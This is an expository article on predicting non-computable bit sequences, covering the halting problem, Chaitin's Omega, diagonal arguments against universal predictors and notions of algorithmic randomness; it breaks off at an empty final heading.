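# Learning regularities in non-computable sequences

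## What is a non-computable sequence, and what does it mean to predict one?

A non-computable sequence is an infinite sequence of bits, 0s and 1s, that no computer program can produce. The idea comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what step-by-step procedures can do, and goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing's work in 1936. Sequence prediction is a different subject, closer to statistics, in which the bits of a sequence appear one at a time and a rule has to guess each bit before it appears. Although no program can produce a non-computable sequence, a program can predict some of these sequences well, say by guessing nine bits in ten correctly, but not others.

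### Programs and computable sequences

A program is a finite text in a fixed programming language, and in this theory it may use as much time and memory as it needs. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described a machine with finitely many internal states that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time. He argued that such machines can compute whatever a person can compute by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. Ordinary programming languages can compute exactly what these machines can, so the choice of language doesn't affect what programs can compute.

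A function is computable if a single program, given any input, produces the right output and halts. A sequence of bits is computable if a single program, given any n, outputs the n-th bit and halts. Turing's machines instead print one bit after another and never stop, but the two definitions are equivalent, since you can find the n-th bit by running such a machine until it has printed n bits. One of his examples is 001011011101111…, where each block of 1s is one longer than the last.

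Pi is another of Turing's examples, and a less obvious one. Its binary digits after the point begin 0010010000111111 and look irregular as far as anyone has checked. The record listed in Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) is 314 trillion decimal digits. According to Eurasia Review's *Pi*, every possible block of 13 decimal digits appears within the first 294.4 trillion places, and mathematicians suspect, but have not proved, that every block of any length occurs as often as it would in random digits. Yet a short program can produce all of pi's digits, so looking irregular is no evidence that a sequence is non-computable.

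Every finite string is computable, as Legg points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, because a program can contain the string and print it. Only infinite sequences can be non-computable, so you cannot show that a source is non-computable from a finite record of its output.

### Most sequences are non-computable

Programs are finite texts, so they can all be put in one numbered list, ordered by length and then alphabetically. Each computable sequence has at least one program on the list, so the computable sequences can be put in a numbered list too, which makes them countable. The set of all infinite bit sequences is uncountable, meaning that no numbered list contains them all. Given any such list, we can build a new sequence whose first bit differs from the first bit of sequence 1, whose second bit differs from the second bit of sequence 2, and so on. This new sequence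 differs from every sequence on the list, so it is missing from the list.

Almost all infinite sequences of bits are non-computable. Chaitin (2006), in *The Halting Probability Omega*, gives the argument in terms of numbers between 0 and 1, reading a sequence of bits as the binary digits of a number. Suppose an interval of length ε/2 covers the first computable number, one of length ε/4 covers the second, and one of length ε/2^N covers the N-th. The lengths add up to ε, which can be as small as you like. So the computable numbers have total length zero, and tossing a fair coin forever would produce a computable sequence with probability zero.

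Turing explained why no program can produce a non-computable sequence by going down the list of programs and flipping the n-th bit of the n-th one. Some programs on the list never output an n-th bit, and no program can determine in general which ones those are.

### The halting sequence and Omega

A counting argument proves that non-computable sequences exist but doesn't give an example. One example is the halting sequence. If we number all the programs that take no input, this sequence has a 1 in place n if the n-th program eventually halts, and a 0 if it runs forever.

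Suppose some program H computed this sequence. H could then determine whether any program p halts on any input x, because writing x into p gives a program without input, which is also on the list. We could use H to build a program q that takes the text of a program p as input, loops forever if p would halt on its own text, and halts otherwise. Given its own text, q would halt if and only if it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

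Hamkins and Nenu (2024) found, in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, that this argument is not in Turing's 1936 paper, although textbooks usually credit him with it. The machines in that paper are designed to run forever. Turing proved there that no program can determine whether a given machine will go on printing bits forever, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still find it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since the question about printing a symbol translates easily into the question about halting.

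No single program can get every bit of the halting sequence right, but individual bits can be known. If a program halts, running it will eventually show that. Some of the 0s can be proved. Chaitin's example is a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, and halts if it finds one. Nobody knew that bit when Chaitin wrote. It is now known to be 0 because the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the hypothesis in November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

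The second standard example is Chaitin's Omega, which Gregory Chaitin introduced in 1975. Run a universal computer (one that can imitate every other) and toss a fair coin whenever it needs the next bit of its program. Omega is the probability that the computer eventually halts:

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that halt,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. The programs have to be self-delimiting, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid one; otherwise the sum could exceed 1. If the only programs that halted were 10 and 110, Omega would be 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, or 0.011 in binary. The real value depends on the choice of computer, so, as Barmpalias (2017) stresses in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*, there is really a family of Omegas, though they share the properties that matter here.

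The digits of Omega are non-computable because they could be used to solve the halting problem. Tadaki (2009), in *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems*, states that the first n bits determine whether each program of up to n bits halts. Given those bits, one can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−|p|) to a running total each time a program p halts, until the total reaches the number given by the n bits. Any program of n bits or fewer that is still running will run forever, because if it halted it would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Omega.

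### The prediction game

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets up prediction as a game in rounds. In each round, the predictor is given the bits so far and predicts the next one, which is then revealed. Formally, a predictor is a function from finite strings of bits to predictions, which are either a 0 or a 1 if the predictor is deterministic, or a probability that the next bit is 1 if it is probabilistic. Either kind is computable if there is a program that computes its prediction for every finite string and always halts (for probabilities, to any requested accuracy).

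Predictors have to be computable for anyone to run them, but the game does not require the sequences to be computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that nature, as far as he knows, is not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians face. One can hold that nature produces only computable sequences, but Sterkenburg considers that position hard to evaluate.

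The simplest score is the error rate, the share of wrong guesses among the first N. Suppose the bits are 11011011. A predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 when they are tied, gets the first, third and sixth bits wrong, an error rate of 3/8. A predictor that guesses 0 at every third place and 1 elsewhere gets none wrong. For an infinite sequence, the score is the error rate as N grows without limit. If the rate never settles on one value, *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) uses the upper limit, the highest level the rate keeps returning to. The best computable error rate of a sequence is the lowest long-run rate that computable predictors can reach or approach on it.

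Unlike error rate, log loss takes the predictor's confidence into account. The log loss on one bit is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. If that probability was 0.9, the loss is 0.152 bits. At 0.5 it is 1 bit, at 0.1 it is 3.32 bits, and at 0 it is infinite.

Take a sequence in which 90% of the bits are 1s. A predictor that states 0.9 every time has an average log loss of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32, about 0.469 bits. That number is the binary entropy of 0.9. In general

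H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p),

which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0.5. No other constant forecast does as well on this sequence. Stating 0.99 every time costs 0.677 bits on average, even though both forecasts amount to guessing 1 every time and both have an error rate of 10%.

Another measure, Kolmogorov complexity, describes the data itself and needs no predictor. The Kolmogorov complexity of a finite string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it and halts. Changing the programming language changes it by at most a constant. A string of a million 0s has very low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in 500 n-bit strings has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity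 for every string, so it is used more in proofs than in practical measurement.

### Non-computable, random, expensive

People run these three properties together, and the examples above are enough to pull them apart.

Computability doesn't depend on how much time or memory a program needs. The quadrillionth decimal digit of pi is beyond the current record, but a known program would reach it. Chaitin makes the same point about halting. Whether the n-th program halts within a trillion years is computable, because you can run it for that long and check. The halting problem is unsolvable only when there is no time limit, so a faster computer doesn't help.

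Randomness is a stronger property than non-computability. Roughly, a sequence is Martin-Löf random, for fair coin tosses, if it passes every statistical test that a program could carry out. No computable sequence is random in this sense, since one such test compares the sequence with the output of the program that computes it. Omega is random. Its first n bits have a Kolmogorov complexity of about n, so no program much shorter than n bits can produce them.

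The halting sequence, whose bits record which programs halt, is non-computable, but Chaitin explains why it isn't random. To work out the first million bits, you only need to know how many of the first million programs halt, and that number takes 20 bits to write down. You can then run the programs in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. A short fixed program can therefore produce the million bits from those 20. This doesn't mean that a computable predictor does well on the halting sequence, because the predictor isn't given that count.

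A sequence's complexity also depends on the kind of machine processing it. Leshem's example is the sequence formed by writing out all binary words one after another: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. A short program can generate it, but for machines with a fixed, finite memory it is as complex as a sequence can be.

### Computing in advance and predicting with feedback

A program that computes a sequence is given only a position n, while a predictor is given the correct values of all the earlier bits. Before guessing bit 1,001 of the halting sequence, a predictor has been given the correct answer to whether each of the first thousand programs halts. After guessing, it is given the correct value of bit 1,001, even if its guess was wrong. No single program could supply these answers for every position.

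This feedback can make some bits of a non-computable sequence predictable. For example, writing every bit of Omega twice, so that 0110 becomes 00111100, gives a sequence that is still non-computable, because a program for it would also give Omega. But a predictor that repeats the previous bit at every even position is always right at those positions. If it guesses 1 at every odd position, it is right half the time there, because half of Omega's bits are 1s in the long run. Its overall error rate is therefore 25%. Without feedback, the copied bits would be as hard to predict as the originals.

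Legg writes that algorithms cannot, by definition, predict non-computable sequences such as the halting sequence. This is true under his definition, which requires a predictor to make no mistakes after some point. Leshem proves that computable predictors can meet this standard on computable sequences and no others. The doubled Omega is non-computable, so no computable predictor meets the standard on it, even though one gets three bits in four right.

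## Why does every computable predictor keep making mistakes?

Every computable predictor makes infinitely many mistakes on a non-computable sequence. If one ever stopped making mistakes, we could use it to write a program that generates the sequence, which would make the sequence computable. Leshem states that a sequence is computable exactly when some computable predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on it.

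### The finite-errors theorem

Half of the proof shows that a predictor can avoid all errors if a program computes the sequence. The predictor counts the bits it has seen, runs the program for the next position and outputs the result.

Suppose a computable predictor P makes its last error on the fifth bit of a sequence that begins 01101. We can write a program that contains those five bits and a copy of P. The program gives P the string 01101, and P guesses the sixth bit correctly because it makes no errors after the fifth. The program adds this guess to the string, gives P all six bits to get the seventh, and continues until it reaches the bit we asked for. P always halts, so the program does too, and the sequence is computable.

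This program gets no feedback after the fifth bit and needs none, because once a predictor has stopped making errors, the feedback always matches its guesses.

The proof doesn't give a way to find the program, because you would have to know which error was the last. A predictor that has been right a million times in a row may still be wrong on the next bit.

The theorem also requires a predictor to answer before the bit appears. A rule for the halting sequence could start every bit at 0 and change it to 1 if the corresponding program halts. Every bit would end up correct after at most one change, but no program can determine in general whether a 0 is final. *Sequential-Innovation Reducibility and the Innovation Spectrum* (Leshem, 2026) excludes approximations of this kind unless their final value is available at prediction time.

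The same paper extends the theorem to predictors that can look up the bits of some fixed sequence, even a non-computable one. Such a predictor can make only finitely many errors on a sequence exactly when a program with the same lookup table can compute that sequence. With the halting sequence as the table, a predictor could get every digit of Omega right. It would still make infinitely many errors on some sequences, because only countably many programs use the table and there are uncountably many sequences.

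### Predictors that give probabilities

The theorem also applies to predictors that give probabilities instead of definite guesses. Sterkenburg counts such a predictor as successful on a sequence if the probability it gives to a 1 approaches 1 at the places where a 1 occurs and approaches 0 at the others. A computable predictor can achieve this only on a computable sequence, which we can prove by rounding its probabilities to 0 or 1.

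If the probabilities converge, then from some point on the predictor always gives more than 3/4 to the bit that occurs. A program can calculate the predictor's probability of a 1 to within 1/4, then guess 1 if the result is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. When the next bit is 1, the exact probability is above 3/4, so the calculated value is above 1/2. When the next bit is 0, the exact probability is below 1/4 and the calculated value is below 1/2. The rounded guesses are therefore all correct from that point on, and the finite-errors theorem gives a program for the sequence. (The program works with an approximation because no general procedure can decide whether a computable number is exactly 1/2.)

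On a non-computable sequence, a computable predictor must infinitely often give the wrong bit a probability of at least 1/4. Each time, its log loss is at least −log₂ 0.75, or about 0.415 bits, so its total log loss grows without limit. Its average loss per bit can still be tiny if this happens rarely.

### A defeating sequence for each predictor

Following Legg, we say that a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it. Although every computable sequence has a predictor that learns it, no computable predictor learns every sequence, even among the computable ones.

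The American philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, an attempt to define how strongly evidence supports a prediction. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took the aim of Carnap's programme to be a universal learning machine, and used a diagonal argument to show that no such machine can exist.

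Legg gives the argument for predictors that guess a single bit. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence whose first bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess on the empty string. Each later bit is the opposite of its guess given all the bits before it, so the predictor is wrong on every bit. The sequence is computable because a program can run the predictor and flip each guess.

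One computable predictor, the majority rule, guesses the more common bit so far, or 0 in a tie. Before any data there is a tie, so it guesses 0 and we make the first bit 1. Now 1s are in the majority, so it guesses 1 and we make the second bit 0. That produces another tie, and the pattern repeats. The resulting sequence, 101010…, is very simple, but the majority rule gets every bit of it wrong.

A rule that counts transitions learns this sequence almost at once. Leshem's version counts how often 0 and 1 have each followed the last bit's value, and guesses the more common one, or 0 if they are tied. On 101010… it gets bit 1 wrong because it has no data, and bit 3 wrong because nothing has yet followed a 0. It makes no further errors. But the transition rule has its own defeating sequence, 110 1100 1100 1100…, in which the block 1100 repeats forever. On that sequence, the majority rule guesses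 1 at every place after the first and is right about half the time. A rule that counts what follows each pair of bits would soon learn the repeating block, but one can defeat that rule in the same way.

So for each predictor there is a sequence that it always gets wrong. No single sequence can make all predictors wrong on every bit, because a predictor that always guesses 0 and one that always guesses 1 are never wrong about the same bit. Svozil (2026) makes the point with trading programs in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*. For any program that bets on the price of an asset, there is a computable series of prices that falls whenever the program has bet on a rise and rises whenever it has bet on a fall. The program loses every bet, but a program that makes the opposite bets on the same prices wins every time.

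By the finite-errors theorem, any one non-computable sequence makes every computable predictor err infinitely often. The theorem doesn't imply that any of them errs on every bit, or even on most bits.

### How badly a probabilistic predictor can do

Giving probabilities keeps a predictor from being wrong on every bit, but it can still do much worse than another predictor. Leshem measures this by expected loss, which on each bit is the probability the predictor gave to the wrong value. This is also its chance of error if it guesses at random using its stated probabilities. For every computable probabilistic predictor, there is a computable sequence on which its expected loss over the first N bits is at least N/3, for every N, while some other computable predictor gets every bit right.

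An algorithm builds the sequence one bit at a time. It calculates the predictor's probability of a 1 to within 1/6, then makes the next bit 0 if the result is 1/2 or more and 1 otherwise. Either way, the predictor gave the wrong bit a probability of more than 1/3, so over N bits these probabilities add up to more than N/3. Calculating to within 1/100 would raise this bound to 0.49N.

No construction can force every predictor's expected loss above N/2, because a predictor that always states a probability of 1/2 has an expected loss of exactly N/2 on every sequence. Its loss is never higher, but it also never learns a pattern. If we run the construction on it, we get 000…, which almost any other rule would learn.

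Therefore, no computable predictor can perform about as well as every other computable predictor on every sequence. Mixtures can do this for narrower classes of predictors.

### Lists of patterns

Putnam's example of a pattern that any adequate method should be able to learn was a row of objects in which those at prime-numbered places are red. Sterkenburg reports Carnap's reply that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Carnap was willing to consider only laws of finite span, in which the probability of each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. This restriction does answer the diagonal argument, since the sequence that defeats a predictor may not be among the permitted patterns. But a rule whose guess depends only on a fixed number of preceding bits will never stop making errors on Putnam's pattern.

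One can be much more generous than Carnap. If a single program can generate all the sequences on an infinite list, a computable predictor can learn every one of them by following the first sequence on the list that agrees with the data so far. Each error rules out at least one sequence, so if the true one is fifth on the list, the predictor makes at most four errors. Svozil's example is the primitive recursive sequences, which can be computed by programs whose loops all have a number of steps fixed before they start. These include the primes and nearly anything else one would think of computing. But no program can generate a list of all computable sequences, because a predictor that followed the list would learn them all, and every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence.

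Putnam thought scientific practice escapes his own argument. Scientists propose hypotheses as they go along and use the first one that fits the data, so they will eventually settle on any true computable pattern that somebody proposes. Sterkenburg objects that "use the first hypothesis that fits" is only an outline of a method until someone specifies which hypotheses are proposed and in what order. If a program can supply the hypotheses, the complete method is a computable predictor and has a defeating sequence like any other.

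Giving up computability removes Putnam's objection, but the diagonal construction still works. The Solomonoff predictor is an ideal rule that mixes all effective hypotheses, giving more weight to shorter programs. It learns every computable sequence but is itself non-computable. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) applies the construction to this predictor too, producing a sequence with a definite rule that no program can carry out.

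### No best predictor

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) gives a simple way to improve any computable predictor m. Given a computable sequence s that m doesn't learn, the new predictor starts by copying m. After an error it switches to guessing the bits of s, after another error it switches back to m, and so on.

If the data come from a sequence that m learns, m eventually makes its last error. After that, the new predictor can be wrong at most once more, because that error would switch it back to m for good. The same reasoning applies if the data are s. So the new predictor learns s as well as everything that m learns. We could improve the majority rule in this way by adding 101010…, but the improved rule is still computable, so it also has a defeating sequence.

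For some pairs of predictors, neither is better than the other. Reversing all of m's guesses, for example, gives a predictor that learns none of the sequences that m learns, which Belot calls m's evil twin. Zhu and Kinzel (1998) prove in *Anti-Predictable Sequences* that if a predictor does better than chance on one sequence, it does worse than chance by the same margin on another that is no more complicated. Such a sequence can be built by choosing each bit so that the predictor is wrong exactly where it was right on the first sequence, which turns 70% correct into 30% correct. Zhu and Kinzel conclude that any predictor that performs well relies on assumptions, usually unstated, about which sequences are likely.

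### Powerful predictors are complex

A program that generates a predictor's defeating sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few lines of code that reverse its guesses. Legg defines the complexity of an infinite sequence as the length of the shortest program that generates it, and uses this construction to show that the defeating sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence.

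Suppose a predictor learns every computable sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence that defeats it must have complexity greater than n, or the predictor would have learned it. The predictor's own complexity is therefore at least n minus a constant.

A complexity slightly above n is also enough. Legg's predictor has one number built in, the count h of programs of up to n bits that go on producing output forever. Before each guess, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough output to include the next bit. It then follows the first one, in alphabetical order, that agrees with the data so far. Eventually, only the h programs that never stop produce enough output, and the data has ruled out the wrong ones among them. For n = 1,000, h takes about 1,021 bits to store in a form that a program can read. No program can work out h for every n, so the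 predictor can't calculate it when needed.

Legg's bound applies to predictors that learn all sequences up to a given complexity. A single complex sequence may still be easy to predict. For example, the rule that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in 0s forever, even if a billion random bits come first. Legg also proves that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose n-th bit some program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps, once n is large enough. That predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, or about four trillion steps in total to guess the 21st bit. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore those whose bits take an extraordinarily long time to compute. Ordinary programs don't generate such sequences, and the obstacle to predicting the ones they do generate is running time.

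For any consistent formal system rich enough to express the claim, there is some m such that, for every n above m, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Such predictors still exist for these values of n. Legg puts m at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and machine.

### How common success is

Belot also notes that each predictor, computable or not, learns only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. As in the proof of the finite-errors theorem, a finite starting string and the predictor's guesses together determine each sequence it learns, and there are only countably many finite strings.

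Belot then relaxes the standard to allow infinitely many errors, provided the predictor's error rate falls to zero. Every predictor now succeeds on uncountably many sequences and fails on uncountably many, so counting no longer distinguishes the two sets by size. Belot therefore uses a topological notion of size, which one can explain with a game. Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns to add a block of bits of any finite length. A set of sequences is meagre, or negligibly small, if the second player can always keep the resulting sequence out of the set.

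The sequences on which a given predictor succeeds form a meagre set, even if success only requires the error rate to fall to zero. The proof uses the Banach–Mazur game, in which two players take turns extending a string. If the string is k bits long when the second player's turn begins, that player adds k more bits, each the opposite of what the predictor would guess. At least half of the predictions so far are then wrong. The second player does this on every turn, so the error rate can't fall to zero.

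If the predictor and the sequence must both be computable, successes and failures are both countably infinite. Belot still considers failures far more common, in the sense that the second player's strategy is then computable too.

Such comparisons describe the space of all sequences and don't show which ones we are likely to meet. A topologically small set can even have probability one. If we toss a fair coin forever, the share of 1s settles at one half with probability one, yet the sequences with this property form a meagre set, because the second player can keep adding long runs of 1s.

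### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

The finite-errors theorem allows a computable predictor's error rate to be below one half, or even to fall to zero. Belot's first example takes any non-computable sequence and puts its bits at places 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with a 1 everywhere else. The new sequence is non-computable for the same reason as the doubled Omega. A predictor that always guesses 1 makes at most six errors in the first million bits, and its error rate falls to zero.

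In that example, the predictor does no learning. It succeeds because the fixed sequence 111… agrees with the data almost everywhere. Belot's other example has no such fixed approximation. It contains the first bit of a non-computable sequence twice, the second bit four times, the third eight times, and so on. A predictor that repeats the previous bit can be wrong only at the start of a block, so it makes at most 20 errors in the first 2,097,150 bits.

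Yet every computable sequence differs from this one in a share of places that does not tend to zero. If that share did tend to zero for some computable sequence, taking the majority bit in each block would recover all but finitely many bits of the original sequence, so the original would be computable. Repeating the last bit still works because the predictor sees each true bit before predicting the next.

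## How often must a predictor be wrong?

Belot's method of spreading non-computable bits thinly also works with the halting sequence. If we put its bits at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a 0 everywhere else, the result is still non-computable. But only 20 powers of two lie between 1 and a million, so a predictor that always guesses 0 makes at most 20 errors in the first million bits, and its error rate falls to zero as the sequence continues.

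At the other extreme, every computable predictor gets about half of Omega's bits wrong in the long run. Non-computability alone therefore doesn't determine the error rate, and we need stronger properties to bound it. Mathematicians introduced most of these properties while looking for a definition of a random sequence. Each of the four below excludes some sequences that the one before it allows.

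### No certain predictions

On the sparse halting sequence, a predictor can be certain of the bits at positions 3, 5, 6, 7 and infinitely many others. Tadaki (2013), in *Phase Transition and Strong Predictability*, lets predictors abstain and calls a sequence strongly predictable if some computable predictor makes infinitely many guesses on it, all of them correct. The doubled Omega is also strongly predictable, because a predictor can abstain at the odd positions and repeat the previous bit at the even ones.

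A less obvious example comes from changing the formula for Omega so that each halting program p adds 2^(−2|p|) instead of 2^(−|p|). Tadaki proves that the binary digits of this number are strongly predictable, even by a machine with fixed, finite memory. This is because, for every n, the first n digits have a Kolmogorov complexity of n/2, give or take a constant. A long run of 0s would add many digits and almost no complexity, so no run of 0s can exceed a certain length. Let m be the greatest length that occurs infinitely often. From some point on, a 1 follows every run of m 0s, and a predictor that guesses only at those places is always right.

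A sequence can be easy to predict most of the time even if it allows no certain predictions. Suppose we toss a coin that lands 1 nine times in ten. Always guessing 1 is wrong only 10% of the time. But any guess has at least a 10% chance of being wrong, so the chance that a predictor's first k guesses are all right is at most 0.9^k, which is about 0.5% for k = 50 and tends to zero as k grows. Since there are only countably many computable predictors, the tosses produce a sequence that isn't strongly predictable with probability one.

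### No selection of bits changes the frequency

*Predictability and Randomness* (Schubert, 1977) recounts Richard von Mises's 1919 attempt to define randomness by the failure of gambling systems. If tosses are random, a gambler shouldn't be able to improve the odds by choosing which tosses to bet on. Von Mises didn't settle which methods of choosing to allow, and in 1940 Alonzo Church proposed allowing those that a program can carry out.

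A selection rule determines whether to select each bit using only the bits before it. A sequence is Church stochastic if, for every computable selection rule that selects infinitely many bits, the fraction of 1s among the selected bits tends to 1/2. Flips of the coin that lands 1 nine times in ten fail this test for the rule that selects every bit. The sequence 010101… passes for that rule but fails for the one that selects every second bit.

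On a Church stochastic sequence, every computable predictor has an error rate of exactly one half. This is because a computable rule can select the positions where the predictor guesses 1, or those where it guesses 0. If the selected set is infinite, half of its bits are 1s, so half of the predictor's guesses there are wrong.

The converse is false, as Steifer (2019) shows in *Computable Prediction of Infinite Binary Sequences with Zero-One Loss*. Suppose every computable predictor is wrong half the time on some sequence, and we replace the bits at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on with 0s. Every computable predictor is still wrong half the time, because these positions are too rare to affect its error rate. But a rule that picks out these positions yields only 0s, so infinitely many bits can be predicted with certainty.

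Church's definition also admits sequences that don't look like coin tosses. Jean Ville found the problem in 1939, and Steifer first presents Ville's construction for a finite number of rules. With three rules, there are eight possible combinations of rules that select the next bit. We keep a separate list 010101… for each combination and take the next bit of the sequence from the list for the current combination. The bits that any one rule selects then come from four of the lists. Since each list alternates and starts with 0, those bits always include at least as many 0s as 1s, and at most four more, so the share of 1s tends to one half. The construction extends to all the computable rules by adding them one at a time, slowly enough for the surplus of 0s to stay negligible.

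Ville's sequence is therefore Church stochastic, but no initial segment of it has more 1s than 0s. In fair coin tosses, the lead would switch between 0s and 1s infinitely often with probability one.

### No betting strategy wins without bound

A gambler starts with one unit of capital and, before each bit, stakes any part of it on 0 or on 1. A correct bet wins the amount of the stake and a wrong one loses it. If d(x) is the gambler's capital after a string x, then

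d(x) = (d(x0) + d(x1)) / 2,

where x0 and x1 are the string x followed by a 0 or a 1. A function with this property is a martingale, and it succeeds on a sequence if the capital exceeds every limit. A sequence is computably random if no computable martingale succeeds on it.

Ville's sequence isn't computably random, because a gambler can win an unlimited amount by betting one unit on 0 every time. The gambler's capital is always 1 plus the lead of 0s over 1s. There are never fewer 0s than 1s, so the capital never runs out. The lead also grows without limit, though too slowly to affect any error rate. If the lead were bounded, there would be a highest lead that recurred infinitely often, and from some point on the bit after each recurrence would have to be a 1. A selection rule could pick out those bits, which contradicts the way Ville built the sequence.

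The difference comes from variable stakes. As Steifer explains, a sequence is Church stochastic exactly when no computable gambler succeeds on it by staking, on each bit, either nothing or one fixed fraction of the capital. If these gamblers must bet on every bit, the sequences on which none of them succeeds are exactly those on which every computable predictor has an error rate of one half. A fixed fraction is enough to exploit a lasting bias. If a rule selects 1,000 bits and 600 of them are 1s, staking a tenth of the capital on 1 each time multiplies the capital by 1.1^600 × 0.9^400, or about 3.4 million.

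A gambler could do even better on a strongly predictable sequence by staking everything on each prediction, since every prediction is certain to be right. After k predictions the gambler's capital would have multiplied by 2^k. Tadaki uses this strategy to prove that Omega is not strongly predictable, since no computable martingale succeeds on Omega.

### Martin-Löf randomness

Even a computably random sequence can be highly compressible. To build one, we list all programs that might describe a betting strategy. The k-th program joins at position 2^k, with its capital scaled to 2^(−k), if it is a genuine strategy that always produces a stake. We then choose each bit so that the total capital of the strategies that have joined doesn't rise. Such a bit always exists because the current total is the average of the two possible next totals. The total therefore never exceeds 1, and no computable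 strategy's capital can grow without bound.

To reproduce the first million bits of this sequence, we need to know only which of the first 19 programs are genuine strategies. That takes 19 bits, plus a short fixed program. The sequence is non-computable because no program can determine which programs in the whole list are genuine strategies.

Martin-Löf randomness, which Per Martin-Löf defined in 1966, excludes such cases. In his definition, a test consists of sets of sequences U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on. A program must be able to list the finite starting strings that put a sequence in each set, and fair coin tosses must produce a sequence in U_k with probability at most 2^(−k). A sequence fails the test if it is in every set, and it is Martin-Löf random if it fails no test. For example, let U_k contain the sequences whose first k pairs of bits are all either 00 or 11. Fair coin tosses produce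 a sequence in U_k with probability exactly 2^(−k), and the doubled Omega is in every U_k, so it fails this test.

The sequences that fail any one test form a set with probability zero, and there are countably many tests, so a fair coin produces a Martin-Löf random sequence with probability one. We can define randomness for a biased coin, or any other computable probability law, by measuring the sets with that law's probabilities instead.

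Several other definitions are equivalent. As Lutz recounts in *The Dimensions of Individual Strings and Sequences*, Levin and Chaitin proved that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when there is a constant c such that, for every n, the Kolmogorov complexity of its first n bits is at least n − c (using self-delimiting programs). The sequence we built from 19 bits of information clearly isn't random in this sense. The equivalent definition in terms of betting has to allow a wider class of gamblers, those whose capital a program can approximate from below, even if it can't compute how close the approximation is.

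Schubert gives a version in terms of predictors. A predictor that always states a probability of 1/2 has a log loss of n bits on n bits of data. A sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no effective predictor ever beats this loss by more than some fixed number of bits. Effective predictors here again include some that a program can only approximate from below.

### Why no computable predictor beats chance on Omega

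Steifer proves that every computable predictor has an error rate of one half on a Martin-Löf random sequence, and Omega is one. When a predictor guesses fair coin tosses, each guess has a 50% chance of being wrong, whatever the predictor has seen so far. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its error rate over N tosses differs from 1/2 by at least ε is at most

2e^(−2Nε²).

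For N = 100,000 and a difference of one percentage point, the bound is about four in a billion. A program can list the strings of each length on which the predictor's error rate differs from one half by at least ε, and the bounds for all N add up to a finite number. These sets therefore form a variant of a Martin-Löf test, and a random sequence such as Omega can fall in only finitely many of them. So for every ε > 0, the predictor's error rate on Omega stays within ε of one half from some N on. According to Leshem, predicting probabilities instead of bits doesn't help either, because the expected loss per bit can't fall below one half in the long run.

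The halting sequence is more predictable than this. A program can list the positions of its 1s by running all programs and noting which ones halt, and Steifer proves that for any sequence whose 1s can be listed by a program, some computable predictor has an error rate that doesn't tend to one half. If the share of 1s doesn't tend to one half, always guessing 0 is such a predictor. If the share does tend to one half, a predictor can wait before guessing a long stretch of bits until the listing program has found 1s at 40% of the positions in it. The predictor then guesses 1 at those positions and 0 at the rest. It errs only on the 1s not yet found, which make up about 10% of the stretch.

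### The best computable error rate

For a sequence X, write E_N(P, X) for the number of errors that a predictor P makes on the first N bits. Leshem defines the best computable error rate as

e(X) = inf_P limsup_{N→∞} E_N(P, X) / N.

Here P ranges over the computable predictors that guess a definite bit. The limsup is the upper limit of a predictor's error rate, and the inf is the greatest lower bound of these upper limits. This bound is 0 for the sparse halting sequence, 1/4 for the doubled Omega and 1/2 for Omega.

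Every value in between also occurs, as Macleod, Pokrovskii and Rachinskii (2009) prove in *Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability*. For example, a sequence with the bits of Omega at every fifth position and 0s everywhere else gives a rate of 10%. Every computable predictor is wrong at half of the Omega positions, but it can be right at all the other positions by predicting 0.

On some sequences, every computable predictor has an error rate above one half. Reversing a predictor's guesses is guaranteed to bring such a rate below one half only if the rate converges, and Steifer constructs a sequence on which no computable predictor's error rate converges. The construction returns to each predictor infinitely often, each time adding bits that the predictor guesses correctly until its overall error rate is below 1/4. It does the same for the predictor that makes the opposite guesses,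 and whenever that predictor's error rate is below 1/4, the original's is above 3/4. Every computable predictor's error rate therefore falls below 1/4 and rises above 3/4 infinitely often. Since the definition uses the upper limit, the best computable error rate is at least 3/4, although guessing by coin toss would be wrong only about half the time.

### Error rate and compressibility

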